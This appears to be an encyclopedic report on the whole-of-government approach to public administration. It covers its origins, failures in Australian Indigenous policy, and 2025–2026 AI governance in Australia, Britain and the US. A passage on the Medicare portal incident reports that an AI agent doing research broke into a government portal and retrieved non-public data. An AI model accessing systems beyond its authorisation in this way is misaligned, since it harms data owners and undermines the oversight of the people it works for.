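# The whole-of-government approach in national AI strategies and AI risk preparedness

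## What the whole-of-government approach is and where it came from

The whole-of-government approach is a doctrine of public administration in which departments whose work bears on the same problem pursue a shared goal and give the public a single response. It took its present shape in Britain and Australia between 1997 and 2004, first in social policy and then in security as well. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence through bodies such as Australia's 2026 Office of AI.

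The usual definition of the whole-of-government approach comes from *Connecting Government* (2004), a report by the Australian government's Management Advisory Committee. As quoted in Christensen and Lægreid's *The Whole-of-Government Approach to Public Sector Reform* (2007), it describes public agencies "working across portfolio boundaries to achieve a shared goal" and "an integrated government ...". A portfolio is the group of departments and agencies under one minister. The committee added that this work can be formal or informal and can involve policy, programme management or service delivery.

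Two agencies that keep each other informed while pursuing separate targets do not have a shared goal. An integrated response means that a citizen or company deals with one policy rather than several that might undercut each other. Hunt (2005), in *Whole-of-government*, a study of Australian health policy, describes arrangements ranging in formality from joint legislation to a "gentlemen's agreement". The word "whole" is slightly misleading because the definition concerns particular issues, so two agencies can take a whole-of-government approach to one issue while the rest of the state carries on as before.

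Christensen and Lægreid treat "whole-of-government" as an umbrella term for responses to fragmentation, and doubt that it amounts to a coherent set of tools. The British speak of joined-up government, Canadians of horizontal management and Americans of collaborative public management, all meaning much the same thing. The definition doesn't specify who decides when agencies disagree, whose money they spend, or which minister answers to parliament if the plan goes wrong, and much of the argument about the approach is about these questions.

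### The problem it answered

From the 1980s, governments in Britain, Australia and New Zealand restructured their public services in a style scholars call New Public Management. They created single-purpose bodies, moved authority out to regulators, service agencies and state-owned companies, and judged each body on its own performance.

Shergold (2004) described the change in *Once was Camelot in Canberra*, a lecture he gave while head of the Australian prime minister's department. Central agencies, which serve the head of government or control money across departments, had handed decisions about staff, pay and resources to the heads of individual departments. Those heads now had to account for results, rather than mostly for following procedure. Private and community organisations competed to do work that a state employment service had done for more than fifty years. Shergold thought that,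 on balance, these changes had made public servants more productive.

The new boundaries made it harder to deal with problems that crossed them. *Tackling Wicked Problems* (2007), a discussion paper from the Australian Public Service Commission, gives the example of school canteens. Suppose officials measure progress against child obesity by whether canteens still sell unhealthy food. The canteens can meet that target while some children skip lunch, save the money and buy junk food on the way home. According to a television programme that the Commission cites, this happened in some schools in New South Wales. Officials would then record progress even though nobody was responsible for the children's health. Two urban planners at Berkeley, Rittel and Webber, had coined the term "wicked problems" in 1973 for problems like this, where the parties disagree about the causes, no solution is final,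 and no single organisation's remit covers the whole problem.

The way programmes were funded made this worse. Hunt notes that nearly every programme had its own funding channel, so two departments, or two parts of one department, could fund separate programmes for the same people without knowing about each other. Officials call a body that works within its own remit with little regard for others a silo.

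Ministers also had a more self-interested reason to want change. Christensen and Lægreid argue that ministers had delegated authority partly to avoid blame, but the public blamed them anyway. By then they lacked the powers and information to respond. The approach was therefore intended from the start partly to make agencies cooperate and partly to regain control over them, and these two aims do not always require the same measures.

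Security was a second motive. After the attacks of September 2001, governments in the United States, Britain and Australia worried that one agency might hold information that another needed. New Zealand had a similar concern about biosecurity, and SARS, bird flu and tsunamis added to these worries. A terrorist attack or an epidemic leaves less time for the patient local cooperation that joining up services for the poor mostly requires, and Christensen and Lægreid describe the result as a general tightening up of government.

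### From Blair to *Connecting Government*

Tony Blair's Labour government introduced the phrase "joined-up government" in 1997 to describe how it would tackle poverty, crime, drug use, teenage pregnancy and other problems that cut across departments. According to Christensen and Lægreid, who draw on Pollitt's *Joined-up Government* (2003), ministers hoped to stop policies from undermining each other, make better use of scarce money, bring together people who could work well together but had not done so before, and let citizens use services without being passed from office to office.

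The government began by setting up the Social Exclusion Unit, a policy unit close to the centre of government, in 1997. It then created a Performance and Innovation Unit, appointed ministers whose briefs cut across departments, and published a 1999 white paper, *Modernising Government*, which made joining up formal policy. Hunt attributes some of the government's confidence in joined-up work to the fact that many Labour politicians had seen it succeed in their own constituencies. They nonetheless ran it from the top, and tightened central control while promising more autonomy to the officials who delivered the services. Ling (2002), in *Delivering joined-up government in the UK*, judged the idea still pivotal in Blair's second term, but more muted.

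The political scientist Christopher Hood thought the slogans were new labels for the old doctrine of coordination, and Australian history supports him. Van Gramberg, Teicher and Rusailh (2005), in *Reinventing Government in Australia*, trace the country's use of interdepartmental committees and task forces back to 1911. In 1976 a royal commission called for breaking down silos and proposed a "one stop shop" for citizens' dealings with every level of government. Christensen and Lægreid accept that the question is old, but they think the approach came back in a more comprehensive form. That seems right, because coordination now also had to repair the fragmentation left by two decades of New Public Management.

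Australia took much of its model from Britain, but Australia is a federation. These accounts describe Britain as a unitary state, where the main task is to connect departments with each other. In Australia, the states run or share responsibility for health, housing, education and roads, so federal departments can agree with each other and still depend on state governments to act. In 2002, Prime Minister John Howard spoke of "whole-of-government problems" that crossed the boundaries between departments and between governments.

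*Connecting Government* appeared in April 2004, with a preface by Shergold. The Management Advisory Committee, a forum of department and agency heads that advised the government on running the public service, wrote the report. The Commonwealth of Australia paper summarises the committee's four areas of advice. Departments should fit the structure to the task, since no single structure suits every case. Senior officials should build a cooperative culture and the skills to support it. Agencies should adopt common standards so that they can share information. Budgets and accountability rules should support joint work. The committee called such work costly and time-consuming, and recommended it especially for complex, longstanding problems. Three years later, the Public Service Commission described experience with the approach as mixed.

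The committee's detailed advice on culture included a list of behaviours for members of interdepartmental committees. QUT's teaching text *Whole of Government approach to public management* reproduces the list. Members should look beyond their own responsibilities and build a common agenda, but they should also defend their own position when it is unpopular and avoid "over-compromise". It is hard for an official to do all of this at one meeting.

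Accountability was an even harder problem. In the Australian system, as Van Gramberg and colleagues explain, public servants report through their supervisors to the head of the department, who reports to a minister, who answers to parliament and through it to the voters. This vertical accountability is a large part of what makes the service democratic. The committee saw that it would be difficult for agencies to act jointly, with common standards and shared systems, while each still answered upwards for its own performance. It offered the modest practical advice that departments should consult the finance department early, so as to use whatever flexibility the existing rules allowed.

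### Who decides, who pays and who answers

Governments have a few standard instruments for joint work. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though details vary by country. The funding entries mostly follow from the ordinary rule that a department pays for what it does.

| Instrument | What it changes | Who decides | Who pays | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdepartmental committee | Contact between departments | The members, by consensus | Each department, for its own part | Each minister, for his or her own department |
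| Task force | Whom the staff work for | Its leader, or the minister or cabinet committee above | The host department, or those that lend staff | Whoever commissioned it, until it disbands |
| Lead department | Responsibility | The lead minister, within the powers that minister holds | Each department, unless cabinet moves money | The lead minister |
| Unit in a central agency | Pressure from the centre | The head of government or cabinet, on the unit's advice | The central agency for the unit, other departments for the measures | Formally the departments that deliver, politically the head of government too |
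| Pooled budget | Control of the money | The ministers or officials who hold the fund jointly | The contributing departments, or the treasury | The partners together, against common targets |
| Merged department | The boundary itself | One minister | One department | One minister |

The interdepartmental committee changes existing arrangements the least. According to *Collaborative structures*, a guide by Tasmania's Department of Premier and Cabinet based on the 2004 report, members represent their agencies and clear their positions in advance. They decide by consensus, so a single department can delay or weaken a proposal it dislikes.

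Task force members contribute their skills rather than represent their departments, and some may come from outside the public service. For this reason, the Management Advisory Committee preferred a task force when portfolios disagreed deeply and time was short, provided it had a strong leader and reported directly to the prime minister, a senior minister or a cabinet committee. According to the Tasmanian guide, a task force often consults a committee drawn from the departments its work affects.

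Naming a lead department is a simple answer to the accountability problem, and Hunt reports that two senior Australian commentators, Barrett and Podger, both recommended it. Parliament then knows whom to question, but the lead minister may have to answer for the acts of departments that someone else directs and funds.

A unit in a central agency acts with the authority of the head of government. The Social Exclusion Unit worked this way, and in 2003 Australia set up a Cabinet Implementation Unit to support joint work. Hunt adds that officials and line departments (those that run one policy area, such as health) have less to fear from taking part in a joint project when the prime minister takes responsibility for it. Public servants otherwise avoid risk because they answer to their superiors for whatever goes wrong.

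Pooled budgets directly change the funding channels. In 1997–98 the British Treasury began reviewing spending on programmes that cut across departments, and its July 2000 review included fifteen such exercises. Departments agreed targets across programmes and began reporting outcomes instead of spending and outputs. Pooled budgets are the hardest of the instruments to reconcile with vertical accountability, because a minister who shares control of a fund can truthfully say that a failure was partly someone else's.

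Merging agencies does not fully settle these three questions, because it moves boundaries without removing them. Examples of mergers include Centrelink, which the Howard government created in 1997 toSbring together service networks for 25 government client agencies, and the US Department of Homeland Security, created after the 2001 attacks. Hunt interviewed officials in a single department, Health and Ageing, and found that fragmentation within it was a problem for them too.

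### Design, culture or myth

Christensen and Lægreid offer three ways to understand what governments are doing when they adopt the approach, and each leads an observer to look for different evidence.

On the first reading, the whole-of-government approach is organisational design, in which leaders restructure government so that agencies work together. In the hierarchical version, leaders agree among themselves and impose the change, as Blair's government did. In the other version, which is closer to Canadian practice, departments have their own interests and bargain over the change. If the design reading is right, a reorganisation should produce new units with real powers and funding transferred to them, and behaviour should change fairly soon afterwards. Where departments bargain, the outcome should reflect their relative strength.

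On a cultural reading, public organisations develop their own norms over decades and absorb only the reforms that fit them. Structural change is therefore not enough, and reformers mainly have to cultivate training, trust and a common public service ethic. Change should be slow, and the same committee should succeed in one service and fail in another. Much of the Australian case fits this reading, since the 2004 report dwelt on values and conduct and the government did little major restructuring.

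The approach may also be mostly a myth, meaning a symbol that leaders adopt because it makes them look modern and thoughtful. Hardly anyone will argue against integrated government, so leaders lose nothing by endorsing it. If so, we would expect the vocabulary to spread faster than any change in budgets or reporting lines, consultants to help sell the approach, and a new slogan to replace it before anyone has found out whether it worked. Christensen and Lægreid find some evidence of this in Britain, where "modernisation" and "delivery" overshadowed joined-up government after the 2001 election. In New Zealand, the political scientist Robert Gregory saw a gap between talk and action, and thought the new reforms were "treating the effects rather than the cause".

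These readings can all be true of one government at once, and the Australian evidence does not favour one over the others. The Public Service Commission concluded in 2006 that joint working did not yet come naturally to public servants and would take many years to embed, which fits the cultural account. A year later, staff reported that the worst barriers were in financial and computer systems, which fits the design account better. A more telling test, which Christensen and Lægreid take from Pollitt, may be whether targets that cut across organisations carry the same weight as each organisation's own. Where they do not, an official who spends time on a joint project is neglecting the work on which superiors will judge the department.

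## How coordination across government fails

In 2004, the Australian government applied the whole-of-government approach to the disadvantage of Indigenous Australians, one of the country's hardest problems. It was abolishing the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission, an elected body that had run many Indigenous programmes, and gave those programmes to ordinary departments. Because health, housing, schooling and work all affect each other, the departments were meant to address them together. Shergold called the plan "a bold experiment" when he launched *Connecting Government* that April. Auditors and academics later studied it, leaving an unusually detailed record of what went wrong.

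The Australian National Audit Office's *Whole of Government Indigenous Service Delivery Arrangements* (2007) describes three tiers. A taskforce of ministers set priorities, a group of department heads coordinated the departments, and Indigenous Coordination Centres did the local work. Each centre housed staff from several departments, who negotiated Shared Responsibility Agreements, in which a community took on commitments in return for government benefits. The government also expected departments to pool money for joint projects and change programme rules that did not suit local needs.

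O'Flynn, Buick and colleagues (2011), in *You win some, you lose some*, concluded that the experiment under-performed, with a few exceptions. They found several faults in how the government had set it up, and British and New Zealand governments have had similar problems.

### Coordinators without authority

The manager of a coordination centre ran an office of staff from other departments but was not their boss, because the government had never changed whom they answered to. O'Flynn and colleagues call this omission "glaring". A manager who wanted a health official and an employment official to plan a project together could only ask. Some staff used this as a reason to do nothing. Others complained that people from different departments shared a floor without doing any meaningful work together, so the departments remained siloed within the centres.

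A few centres did well anyway, under managers who interpreted their mandate broadly, built trust, and let staff "break the rules". A skilled manager can evidently work around missing authority, but a government can't count on finding one for every office.

South Australia had a similar problem with its Health in All Policies unit, which began in the state's health department. The unit used Health Lens Analysis to examine how other departments' proposals would affect health. Carey, Crammond and Keast (2014), in *Creating change in government to address the social determinants of health*, point out that the unit had no legislative power and apparently could not stop a policy that failed the analysis. The published documents also gave no guidance on what to do if the unit and a department disagreed. The unit relied on good relations instead, and it worked on transport, migration and water policy.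 Good relations can help improve a proposal when its sponsors are willing to change it, but they help much less in the cases where review matters most, when the sponsors are unwilling.

A British case suggests that authority makes a difference. In 2010, the Cabinet Office, a central agency, set up an Efficiency and Reform Group, which controlled departments' recruitment and their spending on consultants and marketing. According to the National Audit Office's *Integration across government* (2013), departments had little choice but to accept the cuts, and the Cabinet Office announced savings of £3.75 billion in August 2011. But stopping departments from hiring consultants is much easier than getting a nurse and a housing officer to work well together in a remote town.

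Formally putting one department in the lead does not guarantee coordination. From 2006, Australia's federal department for families and Indigenous affairs was the lead department for Indigenous policy, and it came to chair 14 of the 16 committees that coordinated the field. The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Government Coordination Arrangements for Indigenous Programs* (2012) found that the department used these committees mainly to share information. Papers often went out late, and senior members frequently sent more junior staff in their place. The auditors thought the department had been too cautious and should lead more actively. But a committee chair cannot give orders to the members, so the caution may have been realistic.

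### Nobody answers for the result

Vertical accountability can break down when several bodies share a task, because each can do its own part without anyone being accountable for the whole task.

Coordination failed with the Guaranteed Minimum Pension, an entitlement under some British workplace pension schemes. Several public and private bodies shared the work of calculating and paying it, but nobody had set out their responsibilities, and no single body was responsible for the whole process. They passed each other incomplete records and did not properly check the final payments. In 2009, the National Audit Office reported that 85,000 people had together received £90 million too much, or a little over £1,000 each.

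Australian Indigenous policy had a gap in its reporting. Ministers had set three priorities: early childhood, safer communities, and Indigenous employment and wealth. The Australian National Audit Office told a parliamentary committee that each department reported its own activities, but that there was little information about progress on the priorities. For example, a department could show that it had paid for a night patrol without anyone having to show that the town was safer.

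Shared targets do not automatically fix poor coordination. Of the 76 priority outcomes the British government published in 2021, 20 cut across departments. Nine departments shared the goal of reducing crime. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023) describes a shared outcome that some of the responsible departments did not report consistently. It also mentions that England's Covid-19 test and trace service at first had dual reporting lines, which the auditors thought could confuse decisions. An official with two superiors can receive conflicting orders, and the superiors can later blame each other.

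### Budgets that reward separate work

Even when responsibilities are clear, a department has little reason to spend its own money so that another department can save. The National Audit Office estimated that the British government could save £650 million a year by 2020 through better coordinated use of its offices. But departments had little incentive to move or share space if the savings would go elsewhere.

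The funding of the Indigenous Coordination Centres had the same flaw. Each department paid the families department a fee for each staff member it placed in a centre, to cover expenses such as office space, vehicles and computers. O'Flynn and colleagues report that departments withdrew staff when they needed to cut costs. A department that did this saved the whole fee, while the centre and the communities it served bore most of the loss.

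Performance targets can have a similar effect. *Organising for complex problems*, a New Zealand conference paper, examines two joint bodies, the Social Sector Trials and the South Auckland Investment Board. In both cases, departments treated cross-cutting work as an add-on to their "real" work, so neither body met Pollitt's test that shared targets should carry as much weight as each organisation's own.

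Governments have tried to pay departments to cooperate, with limited success. The British Treasury invited joint bids in its 2010 spending review and received two, which made up 0.2 per cent of the controllable spending settled in the review. In 2019, it launched a Shared Outcomes Fund for joint projects. The fund grew to £600 million and had supported 44 projects by May 2023, but the National Audit Office found that year that departments still had little incentive to invest in programmes whose benefits went elsewhere. A special fund can pay for pilot projects, but it does not change each department's main budget.

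Departments hold on to data as well as money. The Treasury and Cabinet Office surveyed 229 British practitioners in 2022, and 62 per cent said that departments' unwillingness to share data was a major barrier to joint work. But 63 per cent said that technical problems made sharing difficult, so some of the apparent reluctance might be due to bad computer systems.

### Joint work that costs more than it gains

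Coordination itself takes time and money, and auditors can occasionally compare this with the gain. Firebuy, a national agency, handled procurement for England's 46 local fire and rescue services. According to the National Audit Office, managing its contracts cost £16.8 million and produced £9.5 million in savings and income. The government abolished the agency. Five centres that handled back-office work for British departments were supposed to save £159 million between them, but they had not done so, and only one had recovered its initial investment.

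Costs and gains are much harder to compare when the aim is to improve people's lives. The Council of Australian Governments, a forum for the federal, state and territory governments, announced trials of joint work with Indigenous communities in 2002, two years before the coordination centres. The trials had eight sites, one in each state and territory, and one federal department and one state or territory department led each one.

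Morgan Disney & Associates' *Synopsis Review of the COAG Trial Evaluations* (2006) draws on separate evaluations of all eight trials. In most places, the partners needed 6 to 12 months to set up structures and sign agreements. Relations between governments improved everywhere, and communities valued the effort, but many of the officials involved had a limited understanding of what "whole of government" meant. There was little evidence of better health, incomes or social conditions, though the evaluators lacked proper baseline data and would have struggled to measure any improvement.

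The consultants thought it was unrealistic to expect more, because such programmes need 10 to 20 years. That seems fair to the people who ran the trials, but it also means a government must pay for years of meetings before it can know whether they are helping, and few governments are that patient. Jarvie and Stewart report in *Multi-level Governance in Aboriginal Community Development* that six of the eight federal department heads gave up their lead role in late 2005. This effectively ended the trial at many sites, and with few exceptions the state agencies lost interest too.

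The most successful site was Murdi Paaki, a region of western New South Wales with 16 communities and about 7,500 Indigenous residents. Jarvie and Stewart describe several things that helped:

- The federal education department led the trial and had money it could move. In 2003, its minister let it set aside uncommitted funds from another programme, and it later created a flexible fund that drew on the whole department.
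- A local team in the town of Dubbo dealt with the communities day to day, and its membership stayed fairly stable. It delivered small projects early, such as refurbishing a cemetery, and refused to make side deals when Bourke's community working party became dysfunctional.
- The communities had a Regional Assembly, made up of the chairs of their working parties, that could negotiate for the whole region. Its chair, Sam Jeffries, insisted that the federal and state education departments stay involved when other lead departments were leaving.

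The Murdi Paaki trial avoided much of what went wrong in the coordination centres because the lead department could commit its own money and the officials who made promises were usually still there to keep them. Literacy scores rose quickly during the trial, mainly because of a reading programme paid for from the flexible fund. Officials in the families department, however, thought an independent evaluation had exaggerated the trial's achievements.

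Even this trial was very demanding. The Dubbo team tried to attend 16 community meetings a month, spread across thousands of kilometres. By mid-2005, the trials as a whole were taking more time, money and effort than their designers had expected, and nobody knows the total extra cost.

In Murdi Paaki, the government's new coordination centres then made coordination harder by adding another party to negotiate with. The head of the Bourke centre joined the Dubbo team while reporting to the families department, which wanted a more directive approach. The education department spent much of the trial's last two years negotiating with the families department.

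### How good the evidence is

Carey and colleagues identified features that went with success or failure across 15 case studies. They searched five databases and some leading journals for work published between 1990 and 2014, which gave them 823 papers. They kept only evaluations of national initiatives that had collected data on success, then dropped one for poor quality, which left the 15.

Successful initiatives tended to involve people at several levels, from ministers to local staff, with a committed leader at each. They left much of the control at the local level and used instruments suited to their purpose and setting. Dedicated money, training, and accountability rules that covered joint work also helped. Central direction alone did little to break down silos. Interdepartmental groups without formal authority in other departments achieved limited change at best. They produced ideas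 but could not carry them out, which made the groups easy targets for budget cuts.

The findings on interdepartmental groups closely match those on the coordination centres, partly because the evidence overlaps. The harshest finding, that these groups can create "serious dysfunction", comes from O'Flynn and colleagues' study of those same centres. Carey and colleagues also list committees and task forces among the instruments that have helped. The safest reading is probably that such groups need formal ties to the departments they depend on.

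In *What Works in Joined-Up Government* (2015), Carey and Crammond also brought together peer-reviewed empirical studies. They called the evidence exploratory and wrote that there was still "no specific body of evidence" for judging whether joined-up government succeeds. Governments have not always used the evidence they have. In 2014, Carey told David Donaldson of *The Mandarin* that a reform of social services in Victoria was "a carbon copy" of an earlier federal programme that had run into these problems.

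Public watchdogs have produced more material. *Working together* (Wilkins, Phillimore and Gilchrist, 2015) collected 112 reports by Australian and New Zealand auditors-general and ombudsmen, studied nine in detail, and concluded that collaboration "remains very problematic for the public sector". However, watchdogs tend to look for things that need improving and pay less attention to successes, so their reports can't show how often joint work fails. Most of the reports also didn't compare existing arrangements with alternatives.

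We know a fair amount about how coordination breaks down, but much less about how often it does, or whether departments working separately would have done better. Most of the research is about social policy, where results take years and have many causes. The faults are also hard to separate. The coordination centres had managers with weak powers, staffing fees, poor training and shifting policy all at once, and a single case can't show how much each mattered.

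### The case for silos

One response to this record is that departments should usually work alone. A line department builds up staff who understand its field and is clearly responsible for the results. Its head can settle an internal dispute with an order, while separate agencies have to keep negotiating. Scott and Gill, in *A Literature Review on Joint Ventures*, add that governments divide themselves into smaller units because these are easier to manage, and that some problems will always cross the boundaries. Eliminating silos altogether is therefore unrealistic.

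Silos have also worked better than their reputation suggests. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government observes that governments have made more progress on problems that one agency could handle alone, which is partly why so many of the remaining problems cross agency boundaries. This is a reason to coordinate selectively. The National Audit Office similarly finds that joint work is not always necessary or beneficial, but that some policies cannot be delivered without it.

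*Contingent Collaboration* (Scott and Merton, 2022) describes New Zealand's Toolkit for Shared Problems, which officials developed in 2017 to help match problems with the right kind of joint work. They based it on a review of the country's experience since 2004. Officials using the toolkit first decide whether agencies need to pursue a policy goal together, share a function or profession, or deliver services together. They then ask how much each agency would have to sacrifice. The toolkit has 18 models, six for each type of problem, ranging from informal cooperation to structural reorganisation.

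The main rule is that the more agencies have to give up, the more formal the powers and accountability need to be. For instance, a carbon-neutral public service might need a binding arrangement, while broader cooperation on environmental management can stay voluntary. The Indigenous Coordination Centres did not follow this rule. They required departments to give up staff time, money and some control over priorities, but the centres' managers had hardly any formal powers.

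The rule is plausible, but it comes from one small country's experience, and Scott says it is not clear that the same conditions apply elsewhere. Scott thinks other governments should work out their own. Governments also need more than the right model. In the New Zealand cases, joint work went best when public servants thought the goal was worthwhile and believed that others would keep up the effort for long enough. Officials at most of the Australian trial sites had little reason to expect that effort to last after six of the eight department heads gave up the lead.

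## How AI strategies and AI safety institutes divide the work

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, states that "Managing AI risks requires a whole-of-government approach." Its safety section, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms. Departments and regulators keep their existing responsibilities. The 2004 definition called for a shared goal and an integrated response, but the plan is closer to having many bodies each do their own part, with one new body to keep them informed.

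### An institute that advises

The government placed the new AI Safety Institute in the industry department. The institute tests advanced AI models and studies "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms, which result from its use. It shares its findings with ministers and regulators, and regulators tell it about gaps in the law.

Other bodies decide what to do with the advice. The Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software, the Attorney-General's Department handles copyright, and the Department of Home Affairs leads on AI and national security. Suppose the institute found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines. If the chatbot did not count as a medical device, the problem might fall under consumer or online safety law instead. The institute could warn the relevant regulators, but the plan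 gives it no power to make any of them take the case.

The institute also has little money. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts its budget at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Canada's institute has about A$10 million a year and Singapore's about A$11 million, while Britain allocated around A$460 million to its AI Security Institute in its 2025 spending review. The Australian institute's budget can pay for some testing and research, but hardly for another agency's response. The institute has a named head, the philosopher and air force reservist Kate Conroy, who can be held accountable for the quality of its advice but not for how regulators use it.

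The case for this design is reasonable. Regulators know their own sectors and have little reason to resist an adviser that takes nothing from them. New Zealand's rule that agencies need formal powers only when they have to give something up would also allow this design. The design is weak when a finding requires an agency to spend money or change its priorities.

### An office at the centre

By July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese thought the plan's approach was too scattered. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, he described the response so far as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He considered this natural, since AI affects every department, but wanted a coordinated approach like those earlier governments had developed for civil aviation and genetics. The same day, he established an Office of AI in his own department.

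The office's remit is narrower than its name suggests. It coordinates agencies to design and legislate new AI standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The standards are to include energy and water rules for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The department's *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper, also proposes conditions for companies that train AI models in the country, and leaves planning approvals with the states and territories.

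Much of the safety work stayed elsewhere. The industry department kept the AI Safety Institute, and responsibility for the consumer safety priorities that the government published five days after the speech is split among several ministers. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarises these priorities as a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.

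The Office of AI can draft standards and bring departments together to discuss them, but parliament has to pass the legislation, which the government plans to introduce in early 2027. The department's description of the office mentions no power to direct other agencies and no fund to pay for their AI work. The office's influence comes from the prime minister, who can raise a dispute in cabinet or tell a reluctant minister to cooperate.

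### What a hub can do

A central office is attractive because it reduces the number of links needed to coordinate work on AI. Albanese's speech mentions ten members of the government with such work: the deputy prime minister, the treasurer, the attorney-general, the ministers for industry, energy, employment, education, communications and home affairs, and an assistant minister for science and technology. If each had to coordinate directly with the other nine, they would need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2, because each link serves two members). If each dealt only with the Office of AI, they would need ten.

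Directly linking *n* parties takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, compared with *n* links through a hub. The numbers are equal for three parties, but the gap grows quickly as more join. If the six states and two mainland territories joined the ten ministers, there would be 153 pairs but only 18 links through the hub. The real saving is smaller because some pairs, such as the education and energy ministers, seldom need to discuss AI. A slow or badly informed hub can also delay everyone who depends on it.

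A hub makes communication between ministers more efficient, but this gives it no authority over them. Suppose the treasurer wanted looser copyright rules to attract AI companies, and the attorney-general refused. The Office of AI would probably learn of the disagreement early and could explain each side to the other. But both ministers would keep their legal powers and budgets, and the office would have to take the dispute to the prime minister or cabinet. A prime minister can settle a few such disputes personally, but not all those that 45 pairs of ministers might produce. The managers of the Indigenous Coordination Centres were also at the hub of a network, and they could still only make requests.

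### The Medicare portal incident

An AI incident soon tested these arrangements. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

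Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

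OpenAI's delay of almost three months was far longer, and Services Australia had good reason to check the report before raising an alarm. According to Albanese, the breach did little harm to anyone's privacy. But the institute's job includes telling the rest of government about AI risks, and it could not do so until another agency told it. A hub needs a rule on who must report to it and how soon.

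Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of agencies' roles, how they should escalate an incident, and what AI companies should have to report, as set out in its *Terms of Reference*. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations but, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), did not release the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. Another is for the Attorney-General's Department to examine a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no reporting duty and set no start date.

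Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could enforce significant penalties. A parliamentary committee on AI, appointed in August, had been pressing for tougher measures. In October, it called for independent experts inside leading AI companies and for security agencies to get early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

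In less than a year, the government moved from an advisory institute to a central office and then to plans for a regulator, which still needs legislation as of early December 2026.

### Britain's new boundary

Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also moved AI policy to the centre of government in July 2026, but he did so by abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

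The government argues that technology runs through all of its work and should not be a separate sector. It also created an AI Taskforce close to the prime minister, modelled partly on the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) attributes the Vaccines Taskforce's success to its powers and clear accountability to the prime minister. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the Vaccines Taskforce had one fairly definite job, while the AI Taskforce is supposed to improve public services and raise growth across the country.

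Critics argue that the change has separated AI from the digital systems it depends on. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, points out that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service. The digital service includes the government's AI incubator, so some AI work is also outside those two departments. Officials who once shared a department must now coordinate across three, each with a wider brief than the old one.

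The digital service's history supports both sides. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, writes that its early success depended on the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments. Dunlop replies, in effect, that the service struggled to achieve digital transformation from the same position. Both can be right, since a central unit's power depends on the backing it has at the time.

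Reorganisation also disrupts work and costs money in the short term. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go. Dunlop estimates that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Supporters think the new structure could eventually be more joined-up, according to Howse and Figueiredo (2026) in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* It is too early to know whether they are right, and most of the criticism dates from the first few weeks.

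Accountability is already less clear than it could be. Patrick Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce, which reports both to him and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. If it fails, each of them could reasonably blame another. Australia added an office without abolishing a department, which avoided the upheaval, but its AI work is also split, with the Office of AI in one department and the AI Safety Institute in another.

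### Taskforces in the United States and a governance group in India

The United States first tried a committee of agencies. In November 2024, its AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, set up and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, which let experts in nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and biology help test the same models. Each member's agency still decided what to do about the results.

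Joint testing also depended on an institute that a new administration could reshape. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The next month, the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre the job of working with other agencies to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, so joint testing remained federal policy.

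In October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a more political body, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Congress created Clayton's post after the September 2001 attacks to make intelligence agencies work together, which was itself a whole-of-government reform. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

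The force has a named leader and the president's attention, which TRAINS lacked. But its deadlines apply to companies and depend on voluntary commitments. They do not specify which federal agency must act if an auditor finds something alarming.

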